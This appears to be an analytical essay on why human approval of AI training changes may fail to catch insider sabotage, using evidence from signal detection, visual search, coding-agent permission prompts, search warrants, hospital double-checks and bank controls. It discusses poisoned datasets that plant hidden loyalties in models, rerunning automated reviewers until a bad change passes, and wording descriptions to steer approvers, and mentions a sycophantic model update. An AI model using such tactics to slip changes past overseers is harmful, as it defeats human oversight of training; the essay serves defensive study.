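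Some older evidence suggests that even ordinary bugs are a reason for caution. Before coding agents existed, McIntosh et al. (2014) studied review in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. As Bodkin et al. note, participation in reviews predicted the number of defects that appeared after release. Those defects can take far longer than 14 days to surface. He et al. accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the AI label may favour safer changes. They claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

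The revert rate is close to useless for deliberate, hidden changes. A revert appears in the records only if the fault causes visible trouble, somebody notices it and traces it to the right change, and the team undoes that change instead of patching around it. Ordinary bugs often meet these conditions because nobody designed them to stay hidden, but an insider's hidden change is meant to cause no visible trouble. If a dataset gave a model a narrow hidden loyalty, the users whom the model served normally would not complain. Lamerton and Roger's tests of finished models mostly missed such loyalties, even though the researchers were looking for them.

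A company's revert rate would barely change even if it caught the insider. In a hypothetical example, a company merges 100,000 changes a year, one of which is sabotage, and reverts 2,000 of the others, or 2%. If it also finds and reverts the sabotage, the rate is 2.001%, and if it never finds it, the rate is 2.000%. No executive would notice the difference, and the worse outcome produces the lower rate. A rate over all changes is a reasonable way to track common, minor faults, but it cannot track one that happens once in several years and might be catastrophic.

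Training changes make the problem worse because their effects arrive late and mixed together. A bad pull request can break a program the same afternoon, but a bad dataset may wait weeks before it goes into a released model with dozens of others, and then nobody can easily tell which one caused an odd behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because users could see the flattery, but an AI company might revert very few training changes simply because it can rarely trace a fault to one of them.

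Even if automatic reviewers explain the flat revert rate, that doesn't show they would catch a malicious insider. He et al. note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate these tools. An insider can also run the tool on his own change repeatedly and rewrite it until it passes, before any colleague sees it. To learn how many deliberately faulty changes its approvers let through, a company would have to plant some itself and count how many they approve.

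## Why reviewers miss faults that are rare

A reviewer with enough time for every request may still approve a bad change, because she has almost never seen one. Suppose 25 reviewers share 300 training changes a day, and one change in 10,000 is bad, through either a serious mistake or sabotage. (All three figures are invented.) A bad change then reaches the queue about once every 33 working days, and each reviewer sees one about every 830 working days, or a little over three years.

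A reviewer learns little from her decisions. If she objects to a sound change, its author will tell her within the hour that it was sound. If she approves a bad one, she will probably never find out, because faults in training changes are hard to trace, so as far as she can tell, approving has always been the right decision.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, splits a reviewer's performance into two parts. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she can tell bad changes from sound ones. The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence she needs before she objects. Two reviewers with the same sensitivity can miss very different numbers of faults if one needs more evidence before she objects.

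Suppose each change arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. On a numerical scale, sound changes score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Bad changes score 2 on average, with the same spread, so her d′ is 2. The two groups overlap, since some sound changes look odd and some bad ones look ordinary. She objects whenever the score is above her threshold. If she reviews 12 changes a day, the results are:

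| Threshold | Sound changes she objects to | How often that happens | Bad changes she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | about twice a day | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | about once in four days | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | about once in three months | 84% |

A reviewer with a threshold of 1 starts a needless argument with a colleague twice a day, and in three years this helps her stop at most one bad change. Her threshold would understandably rise. She may not notice, because she still reads the requests and still knows what a bad change looks like.

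The theory also gives the threshold that minimises the total cost of her errors:

threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(β) ÷ d′

β is the number of sound changes for each bad one, multiplied by the cost of a needless objection and divided by the cost of a miss. If half of all changes are bad and both errors cost the same, β is 1 and the best threshold is 1. If one change in 10,000 is bad and the costs are still equal, the best threshold is about 5.6, at which she misses more than 99.9% of bad changes. Approving practically everything is then the correct policy.

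A high threshold is a mistake only if a miss does far more harm than a needless objection. For a sabotaged model, it surely does. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the best threshold returns to 1. But a reviewer who treats it as only 100 times as bad should use a threshold of 3.3, and will miss about 90% of sabotaged models. She bears the harm of a needless objection today, while the company bears the harm of a miss later, so she could easily settle on a lower ratio than the company would choose.

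Raising sensitivity (d′) to 4, with the same cost ratio of 100, lowers the miss rate at the best threshold from 90% to about 20%. This is a good reason to use tools that make faults stand out. But an insider making a bad change wants it to look sound. Against data like Phantom Transfer's, a reader's d′ is probably close to zero, and then no threshold separates bad changes from sound ones.

### Experiments with rare targets

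The best evidence that rarity raises the threshold comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in a series of images. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers screen simulated baggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later paper on the same effect. Other laboratories have repeated the finding many times. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten.

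Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets were rare (1–30% of images) with one where they were common (40–60%). When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one. Their threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, which is a very large effect for psychology. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from a harmless object.

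Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account of these results, which adds a second threshold for how long someone searches before deciding that nothing is there. A dataset approver who has found nothing wrong in the last thousand files has good reason to stop after a dozen rows. If she does, she never sees row 4,000, so it makes no difference how suspicious she would have been of it.

Training does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards.

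The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction. The larger studies in the meta-analysis found smaller shifts, which may mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons reported enough data for Caruso and colleagues to use. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had a target in 2–5% of images, and few went below 1%. One bad change in 10,000 is a hundred times rarer than 1%. Larger differences in prevalence went with larger shifts in the threshold, so the effect could be worse for approvers, but that is an extrapolation. Approvers also often don't know what kind of fault to look for, whereas baggage screeners know what a weapon looks like.

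In the experiments, feedback after every image made the shift larger, by nearly one standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeated messages confirming there was nothing to find teach people how rare targets are. Without feedback, people are less sure of this, and in some sorting tasks they even begin to count more things as members of the rare category. An approver's feedback is one-sided, since she hears about her needless objections and almost never about her misses. That could raise her threshold faster than no feedback at all, but the meta-analysis did not cover one-sided feedback.

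Instructing people to slow down may not work either. *Individual differences* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced slower responses and pairs of people searching together. Only bursts of trials with common targets and feedback improved the detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, as the theory predicts when a threshold falls. Planting faults in a review queue relies on the same idea. However, Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which forced delays did help.

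### Tiredness, rarity and habit

People often use "fatigue" for three different causes of missed faults, and each needs a different remedy. Tiredness builds up during work and goes away with rest. Rarity affects even a rested reviewer, because its effect depends on what she expects to find. Habit forms when she repeats a response until she gives it with little thought, so its strength depends on how often she has given it and how similar the requests look.

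Overload and desensitisation are hard to separate, as hospital software shows. Programs that warn doctors about drug interactions produce so many alerts that doctors dismiss most of them, and people usually blame alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out that this term is poorly defined, and they set out to separate the two causes using health records. Overload comes from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of picking out the useful alerts. Desensitisation comes from seeing the same alert again and again. An AI company could treat overload by sending each approver fewer or simpler requests, and desensitisation by no longer showing approvers the same uninformative warning.

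The largest test of whether simple tiredness explains missed faults comes from breast screening in England, where two experts examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. According to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, both experts normally read each batch of 30 to 50 women in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both are least attentive to the same women. The researchers therefore had the second expert read some batches, chosen at random, in reverse. Women near the end of the first expert's batch would then be near the start of the second's, so the pair should find more cancers.

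According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in 2016 that reversing the reading order did not improve cancer detection. If attention fell steeply over a batch, a trial this large should have shown some gain from the reversal.

The trial could have missed a smaller harm from tiredness. A batch of 40 is short, and *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a later analysis of the trial's data, notes that many experts report reading several batches in a row without a break. Someone on her fourth batch is tired at both the start and the end of it. Most centres also let the second expert see the first one's decision, so the two readings were not independent.

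The evidence from whole shifts points the other way. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Their reports had major discrepancies in 2% of cases from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. Longer shifts and heavier workloads were also associated with more major errors in a set of 2.9 million examinations. These comparisons are observational, so difficult cases that arrive late in the day could explain part of the difference. Even so, tiredness is a more plausible danger after ten hours than after forty images, which is a concern for approvers who leave reviews until the evening.

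Rarity affects the first image of the morning as much as the last. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. At that rate, an expert sees one cancer in about every seven batches of 40, and reordering the images within a batch doesn't change this. An approver in the running example would see a bad change about 35 times less often than the expert sees a cancer.

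The explanations can overlap. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and asked how often their attention drifted. They attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, rarity causes some misses by making the work dull, and a raised threshold explains only some of the rest. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions a third possibility, that people get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too soon. The equivalent for an approver would be clicking "approve" before she has finished reading.

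### The permission prompts in Claude Code

The closest published evidence on habit comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which many AI engineers use every day. Its standard mode used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In addition, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

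The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they had not stopped objecting in general. They may approve the prompts out of habit, since these interrupt them dozens or hundreds of times a day and look much alike, while a plan is a proposal that they have to read. But people may also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, whereas most individual commands are harmless. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

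To find out what the users were missing, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.) The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic checker, which was about to replace the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people and don't show whether any one tester got worse. If the drop is real, habit, tiredness and a rising threshold for stopping a command could each have caused it. Tiredness is less likely to explain why the early rate was only 17%, since those testers had barely started.

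The study has weaknesses as a guide to approvals of training runs. Anthropic ran it to justify removing the prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. They were also approving the actions of an agent they were directing, so they were in the position of a training change's author, not its second approver. An approver who handles 12 requests a day needs more than four days to review 50, and may form the habit more slowly. Still, the commands in the study were meant to be clearly dangerous, and a bad dataset is rarely that easy to recognize.

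### Why an approval rate proves little

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading, and its experiment supports this. The approval rate could not have shown it alone. If one training change in 10,000 is bad, a reviewer who never makes a mistake approves 99.99% of them:

| Reviewer | Share of changes approved | Chance of stopping a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 99.99% | 100% |
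| Approves everything | 100% | 0% |
| Objects to 3% at random | 97% | 3% |
| d′ of 2, threshold of 2 | 97.7% | 50% |
| d′ of 2, threshold of 3 | 99.87% | 16% |

The best and worst reviewers in the table differ by one approval in 10,000. Over a year of about 3,000 reviews, the perfect reviewer has about a 26% chance of seeing a bad change. In roughly three years out of four, her record would be identical to that of a colleague who approves everything.

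Ordering reviewers to reject more would not help either. The third reviewer in the table could meet a 3% quota by objecting at random and would look stricter than the perfect reviewer.

An approval rate is more informative if the reader knows roughly how many requests deserved rejection, or can compare reviewers who handle similar requests. Records of review time also help, since a reviewer can't read a long document in five seconds.

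### Search warrants in Utah

Judges in Utah provide an unusually detailed example. Police in the United States generally need a warrant from a judge before they search a home or a phone. The officer submits a sworn statement, or affidavit, and the judge decides whether it establishes probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. Like a second approver, the judge checks a request from someone who wants to proceed.

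de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Utah's electronic system recorded when a judge opened each affidavit and when the judge decided. The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved over 93% of applications on the first submission and 98% eventually. (These two rates leave out applications that the officers withdrew.) Approvals took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds and denials 6 minutes 54 seconds.

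The researchers draw a worrying conclusion from the times. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which an average adult needs about four minutes to read, and the clock also covered opening the file, deciding and issuing the warrant. Judges probably read faster than average, but de Figueiredo and colleagues still conclude that they skimmed or did not finish at least half of the warrants they approved. Review time had almost no correlation with the length of the affidavit. (A moderately strong link did appear once the researchers allowed for other factors, with 600 extra words adding about a minute.)

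The innocent explanation is that officers know the standard for a search warrant, which is fairly low, and rarely submit an application that falls short. Court officials offered further explanations when The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported on earlier fast approvals. A judge may have already read and denied the same application and need only check the correction, or an officer may submit several warrants with the same facts. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reports that members of the Utah judiciary also disputed the newer study's conclusions.

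de Figueiredo and colleagues tested several of these explanations. Leaving out drink-driving cases, which are short and formulaic, raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Excluding resubmissions and near-identical affidavits made little difference either. But they had no independent measure of how many applications deserved denial, and they could not read the denied ones, because the state had not kept the text. So they can't say whether 93% is too high.

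The differences between judges are harder to explain away. Some judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they held back the weaker ones, the lenient judges were approving nearly all of a weaker set of applications. An insider who can choose their second approver can likewise pick a lenient one.

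De Figueiredo and colleagues think both readings are partly true. The judges denied some applications and spent longer on those, so they were not pure rubber stamps. When the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved warrants, they found roughly what they expected, that most were justified and a few should have been denied. Several had very weak grounds. One authorised police to collect DNA from two people after a stolen gun was found under a car seat, though nothing in the affidavit connected DNA to the case.

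## When the second check depends on the first: evidence from medication double-checks

A second approver is supposed to catch what the request's author missed, but even a careful one can fail if she starts from what the author told her. Medication double-checks in hospitals, in which a second nurse confirms a dose before the patient receives it, have the same problem. Researchers have observed thousands of these checks.

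A second check is independent if the second person works without knowing or relying on the first person's conclusion, and primed if the first person tells her what she should find, such as the name of the drug or the volume in the syringe. Most centres in the English breast screening trial also used primed second readings.

An invented case illustrates priming. A doctor orders 10 mg of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 14 kg, so the dose is 140 mg. The bottle contains 20 mg per millilitre, which makes the correct volume 7 ml, but the nurse thinks it contains 10 mg per millilitre and draws up 14 ml. She then asks a colleague to confirm 140 mg, at 10 mg per millilitre, in 14 ml. The colleague divides 140 by 10, sees 14 ml in the syringe and signs. Her arithmetic is correct, but she used the concentration the nurse gave her, so the child gets 280 mg, twice the intended dose.

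### How the check should work

The policy of one children's hospital in Sydney spells out an independent check in some detail. It goes roughly like this:

1. The first nurse prepares the dose and asks a colleague to check it, without telling her anything about it.
2. The colleague reads the doctor's order on the patient's chart and looks up when the patient last had the drug.
3. She works out the right dose for the patient's weight herself.
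4. She reads the labels on the drug and on any fluid used to dilute it.
5. She compares her result with what is in the syringe or cup.
6. She confirms that this is the right patient.

In the invented case, she would have read 20 mg on the label, calculated 7 ml and asked why the syringe held 14.

The procedure depends on the chart, where the doctor wrote the order, so the second nurse can compare the first nurse's work with something the first nurse did not produce. A training change usually has no such document. The author decides what the change should do, prepares it and writes the description that the approver reads, and an AI agent may have drafted all of it. An approver who reads "6,000 example conversations about tax forms" and then opens a dozen rows will look for tax conversations and find them. To check independently, she would have to look at the data and decide what it would teach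 a model before reading the description.

### What nurses do in practice

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent trained observers into nine wards of the Sydney hospital between April and September 2016. The observers followed 298 nurses, over 95% of the nursing staff on those wards, as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They recorded how each check went. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what each child received with the child's chart.

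Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses carried them out as follows:

| Kind of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses almost always had a second person check the medication, so an audit that counted second signatures would have shown excellent compliance. But almost none of the checks were independent, even though the policy stressed independence and included a flow chart. Westbrook and colleagues concede that some nurses may not have read or fully understood the policy, but they doubt that more training would help, because independent checking on this scale may be impractical on a busy ward. The checking nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

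*Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trouble in a training exercise at a geriatric department in Lausanne, where policy requires an independent double-check for every opioid. Pairs of staff prepared morphine for a mannequin while two assessors scored their double-check on seven items, such as confirming the patient's identity and going back to the original prescription. The median pair performed one of the seven. Almost half of the pairs checked the dosage, and 9% checked the route (whether the drug should be swallowed or injected). The organisers had also put four errors into the scenario, each of which was noticed by between 55% and 63% of the pairs.

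*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken double-checks and what hospitals have done about it. The most common reasons were interruptions, a heavy workload, having no second nurse free, crowded medication rooms and a belief that the dose carried little risk. In one British children's hospital, 85% of the 48 nurses surveyed named interruptions as a barrier, and 65% named the lack of a second nurse.

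Two of the reasons are more worrying for approvals of training runs. Nurses told researchers they were less likely to insist on a check when they trusted the colleague or knew the drug well. Relaxing checks for a trusted colleague is sensible if the aim is to catch mistakes, since reliable people make fewer of them, but it is a bad rule against a malicious insider, who has a strong incentive to earn that trust. Junior nurses were also reluctant to challenge senior ones, just as a junior engineer may hesitate to question an executive's dataset.

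Nurses skip some parts of the double-check more often than others. In an observational study of another British children's ward system that Zhao and colleagues include, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but dose calculations only 30% of the time. The second nurse has to stop and think to check a calculation, whereas she can confirm many of the other steps at a glance. An approver of training changes faces the same temptation to confirm the checkpoint name and file path without examining the data.

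Sometimes the two people don't agree on what the second one is confirming. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust where, under the policy, the second signature was meant to confirm the right patient, drug and pump settings, but nurses thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe.

### Whether the second check catches errors

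On the Sydney wards, double-checking made no measurable difference to the error rate for doses where policy required it. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. These rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. Most errors had little potential for harm. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

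Members of the research team have since argued against mandatory double-checking in Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*. They write that large studies have confirmed that double-checking, as nurses practise it, has no safety benefit. That is a little too strong, because the comparison group contained only 231 doses and the results are compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. Nurses also chose which checks to skip, and they may have skipped them for the doses they were surest about. Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge that 36 independent checks were too few to tell whether independent checking works.

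The result was different for the 1,577 doses for which double-checking was optional. Nurses asked for a check on 416 of them, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the rest. The adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of these checks were also primed, so priming does not always make a check useless. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, perhaps because they were unsure, and a nurse who asks because she is unsure will probably listen to the answer. Nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, so even after the adjustment, part of the difference in errors may come from calmer working conditions.

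This suggests that companies should make it easy for an author to ask for help with a training change that worries her. But voluntary requests don't protect against a malicious insider, who won't make any.

An older trial did find that mandatory double-checking reduced errors. Kruse and colleagues (1992) compared it with single-checking on three wards for elderly patients, over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses of ordinary drugs. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a reduction of 29% but only one fewer error for every 1,160 or so doses. Westbrook and colleagues cite an estimate from the same research that single-checking would save 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, which implies that double-checking took about 20 extra hours for each error avoided. Kruse and colleagues themselves questioned whether so small an effect mattered to patients,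 according to Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*.

A simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018) seems more encouraging. It randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient either a drug that required a double-check or one that did not. Each pair encountered a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Double-checking helped pairs identify the errors, according to PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), a summary on a US government website. All the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. But only seven of 21 double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with two of 22 others.

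With numbers this small, the true effect on dose errors could be anywhere from nothing to very large. The two groups also handled different drugs, insulin and the sedative midazolam, and nurses may be warier of insulin. In a few pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second made things worse by wrongly reassuring her or hurrying her along.

### Why the studies disagree

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, including Westbrook, reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three of the studies as good. One found fewer errors with double-checking, they read another, the Douglass trial, as showing no significant effect, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. *Assessing the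 Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 review, cites them as showing that double-checking as nurses carry it out is not effective, which is a stronger claim than they made.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers count errors. With single-checking, Kruse and colleagues found about 3 errors per 1,000 doses, while Westbrook's team found about 710. Giving drugs to sick children is harder than giving tablets to elderly patients, but it can't be 240 times as error-prone. Kruse's team relied on charts and nurses' incident reports, whereas Westbrook's team put an observer beside the nurse. When a method misses most errors, one ward can appear to make more errors than another just because it reports more of them.

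Koyama and colleagues criticise a trial of insulin injections in which nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while the researchers searched the medical records for errors in the single-checking group. People tend to report fewer errors than an auditor finds, so this design makes double-checking look better even if it doesn't work.

Two recent surveys share a weakness. Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026), in *Medical error in neonatal units*, asked Italian neonatal units how many medication errors they had in a year. Units that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. This is weak evidence for checking everything, because units that checked nothing did not report reliably more errors than units that checked everything. Units in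 northern Italy also had 14.5 times the odds of those in the south and the islands, and units with electronic systems for reporting errors reported more. The survey probably measured the units' willingness to record errors at least as much as the errors themselves.

Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found missed doses on 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions in a Brazilian hospital (4%) and on 27 of 192 others (14%). They call this a 30% reduction, but a ratio of 0.30 means 70% fewer. They identified both the double-checks and the missed doses from the nurses' records. A nurse who keeps careful records would note the check and every dose she gave, so double-checked prescriptions would show fewer missed doses even if the check did nothing.

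The studies also use "double-check" for different things. Only three of the 13 studies in the review by Koyama and colleagues reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The term can cover both a hospital where the second nurse recalculates the dose and one where she glances at the syringe. Defenders of double-checking cite this inconsistency. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, agrees that good studies are scarce but argues for keeping independent checks and using them selectively.

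ISMP is right that poor results for primed checks don't show that independent checks fail. But the Sydney wards show that a hospital can't get the benefit of independent checks just by writing them into its policy. An AI company should expect its own rule to fall short in the same way unless it has looked at what approvers do.

### When the check really is independent

Nobody had good evidence on whether independent double-checking is better than checking by one nurse until *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* was published in March 2026. It is the first randomised trial to address the question directly. The researchers ran 41 two-hour simulations, each with two nurses, at two children's hospitals. The nurses prepared sets of medications that contained deliberate errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an independent double-check. The order of the two conditions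 and the sets of medications were randomised.

Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when they checked alone and 77.7% with an independent double-check. A single nurse missed 33.7% of the errors. If the second nurse had missed the same share of those, pairs would have missed about 11% (0.337 × 0.337). Pairs missed 22.3%, so the double-check gave only about half the improvement expected from this calculation. It also took about five minutes longer for each set of medications.

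The average hides a large difference between groups:

| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught with an independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The fall among the less experienced nurses could be chance. But these nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort when they share a task.

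If the 26% applies to the 73.0% in the table, less experienced nurses caught about 58% of errors as first checkers. Their miss rate rose from 27% to about 42%, and the second nurse had to make up that difference before the pair gained anything. This estimate is rough because the published rates are statistically adjusted.

The result is a limited guide to ordinary work. Nurses in the trial had more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses, whereas serious errors on a ward are much rarer and so easier to miss. Nurses in a simulation also know that somebody is assessing them, so both nurses might relax more on a real ward.

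A survey of cancer nurses helps explain the relaxation. Schwappach and colleagues received answers from 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals that required a double-check for all chemotherapy. Of these nurses, 95% found it reassuring to know that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared, and about half agreed that the double-check meant sharing responsibility. While 30% agreed that some colleagues relied too much on the second person, only 15% admitted that they sometimes did so themselves. And 45% said that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check.

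Even so, 94% of them were convinced of the benefits of double-checking as their own unit practised it. That nurses feel reassured doesn't prove they take less care. But an engineer who knows that someone will review her dataset has the same reason to skip her own final check, particularly if an agent wrote the data and she is late for something else.

### A formula for two checks

The effects described so far fit into one formula. The author checks her own change and misses a share m1 of the faults. The second approver makes a real check on a share *a* of changes and, when she does, misses a share m2 of the faults. For the rest she signs without a real check. A fault gets past the pair only if the author misses it and then the approver either makes a real check and misses it too, or makes no real check at all:

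pair's miss rate = m1 × (a × m2 + 1 − a)

Suppose each person misses 20% of faults when they really look. If the second person really looks every time, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second person really looks only 30% of the time, the pair misses 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or 15.2%, so paying for a second person on every change reduces misses by about a quarter.

Suppose the author relaxes because a second check exists, and her miss rate rises from 20% to 30%. If 30% of second checks are real, the pair misses 22.8%, more than the 20% that one careful person would miss alone. The rise in her miss rate is hypothetical, but it is proportionally no larger than the rise among less experienced nurses, from 27% to about 42%.

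The table shows the same calculation for other shares of real checks. In each case a real check misses 20% of faults.

| Second checks that are real | Pair misses if the author misses 20% | Pair misses if she relaxes and misses 30% | Author's miss rate at which the second check stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 12% | 18% | 33% |
| 30% | 15.2% | 22.8% | 26% |
| 10% | 18.4% | 27.6% | 22% |

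The last column gives the author's miss rate at which the pair does no better than an author who works alone and misses 20%. If every second check is real, the author can become very careless before the rule does harm, but if only one in ten is real, a rise in her miss rate from 20% to 22% is enough to cancel the benefit, and neither she nor anyone else would notice a change that small.

The formula treats each second check as either real or worthless, but the optional checks in Sydney suggest that a primed check is often somewhere in between. It also assumes that a fault the author misses is no harder for the approver to catch than any other fault, which is usually too optimistic. Suppose that 80% of faults are easy, so each person misses 5% of them, and 20% are hard, so each person misses 80% of them. Each person still misses 20% of faults overall, but two completely independent checks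 now miss 13% instead of 4%, because most of the faults the author misses are hard ones that the approver is likely to miss too.

This may be one reason why the pairs in the 2026 trial did worse than the arithmetic predicted. It also means that a second approver adds more if she checks differently from the author, for example by searching the rows for something unexpected after the author has tested the finished model. If both rely on a summary by the same AI tool, their checks have the same blind spots, however conscientiously they work.

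### When the author is the insider

An insider always lets his own sabotage through the first check, so m1 is 100%, and the pair's miss rate is the second half of the formula. If 30% of second checks are real and those have a 20% miss rate, the pair's miss rate is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7, or 76%. An honest pair would miss the same bad change 15% of the time.

When the author is a malicious insider, it doesn't matter whether he relaxes, because he was never looking for the fault. Only the approver might catch it, and priming is most harmful in this case. An honest nurse who names the wrong drug passes on her mistake by accident, but an insider can write the description to direct the approver to the rows he wants her to read and to give her a plausible reason for anything odd in the others.

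The 76% is therefore probably too low. It is based on a real check catching 80% of deliberate faults, but an insider has worked to make his look harmless. If a real check catches only 20% of them, the pair misses 94%. Even if every check were real, the pair would still miss 80%, so for well-hidden sabotage a company gains little from attentive approvers unless it also gives them a better way to check.

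However, an insider may need more than one change to get what he wants. If his plan requires three separate datasets, each with a 76% chance of approval, all three will be approved about 44% of the time. Even a one-in-four chance of discovery may deter someone who would lose his job or go to prison, if he believes the chance is that high. An employee who has seen how his colleagues approve requests will have a fair idea of the real chance.

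## Two signatures and unclear responsibility in bank controls

Hospitals use double-checks mainly to catch mistakes, but banks also have to guard against theft by their own staff. Under a bank's four-eyes rule, one employee enters a payment and a second releases it, and the software prevents the same person from doing both. An employee who wants to send money to his own account must deceive a colleague or recruit one. The second employee should also notice honest mistakes, such as an extra zero. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) notes that international guidelines from 1997 advise supervisors to check that a bank will follow the rule before licensing the bank.

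The second approver's job is easier in a bank than in an AI company, because a payment has a correct amount and recipient, which an invoice or contract usually states. Two people can still approve an absurd payment, so requiring two approvals doesn't guarantee catching a bad dataset.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times revealed the error the following February. Estrada (2025) recounts in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* that a payments employee missed the error, and then so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances ninety minutes after the credit went through, and reversing the entry took several more hours.

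Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, puts the bank's market value at about $150 billion, so the credit was about 540 times what the bank was worth. Seeing the error required no expertise, and it is hard to see how anyone who read the amount could have approved it.

The third employee was looking at balances rather than at the transaction. One wrong entry can go unnoticed among many on an approval screen and still make the totals obviously wrong. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent to checking balances is testing the finished model.

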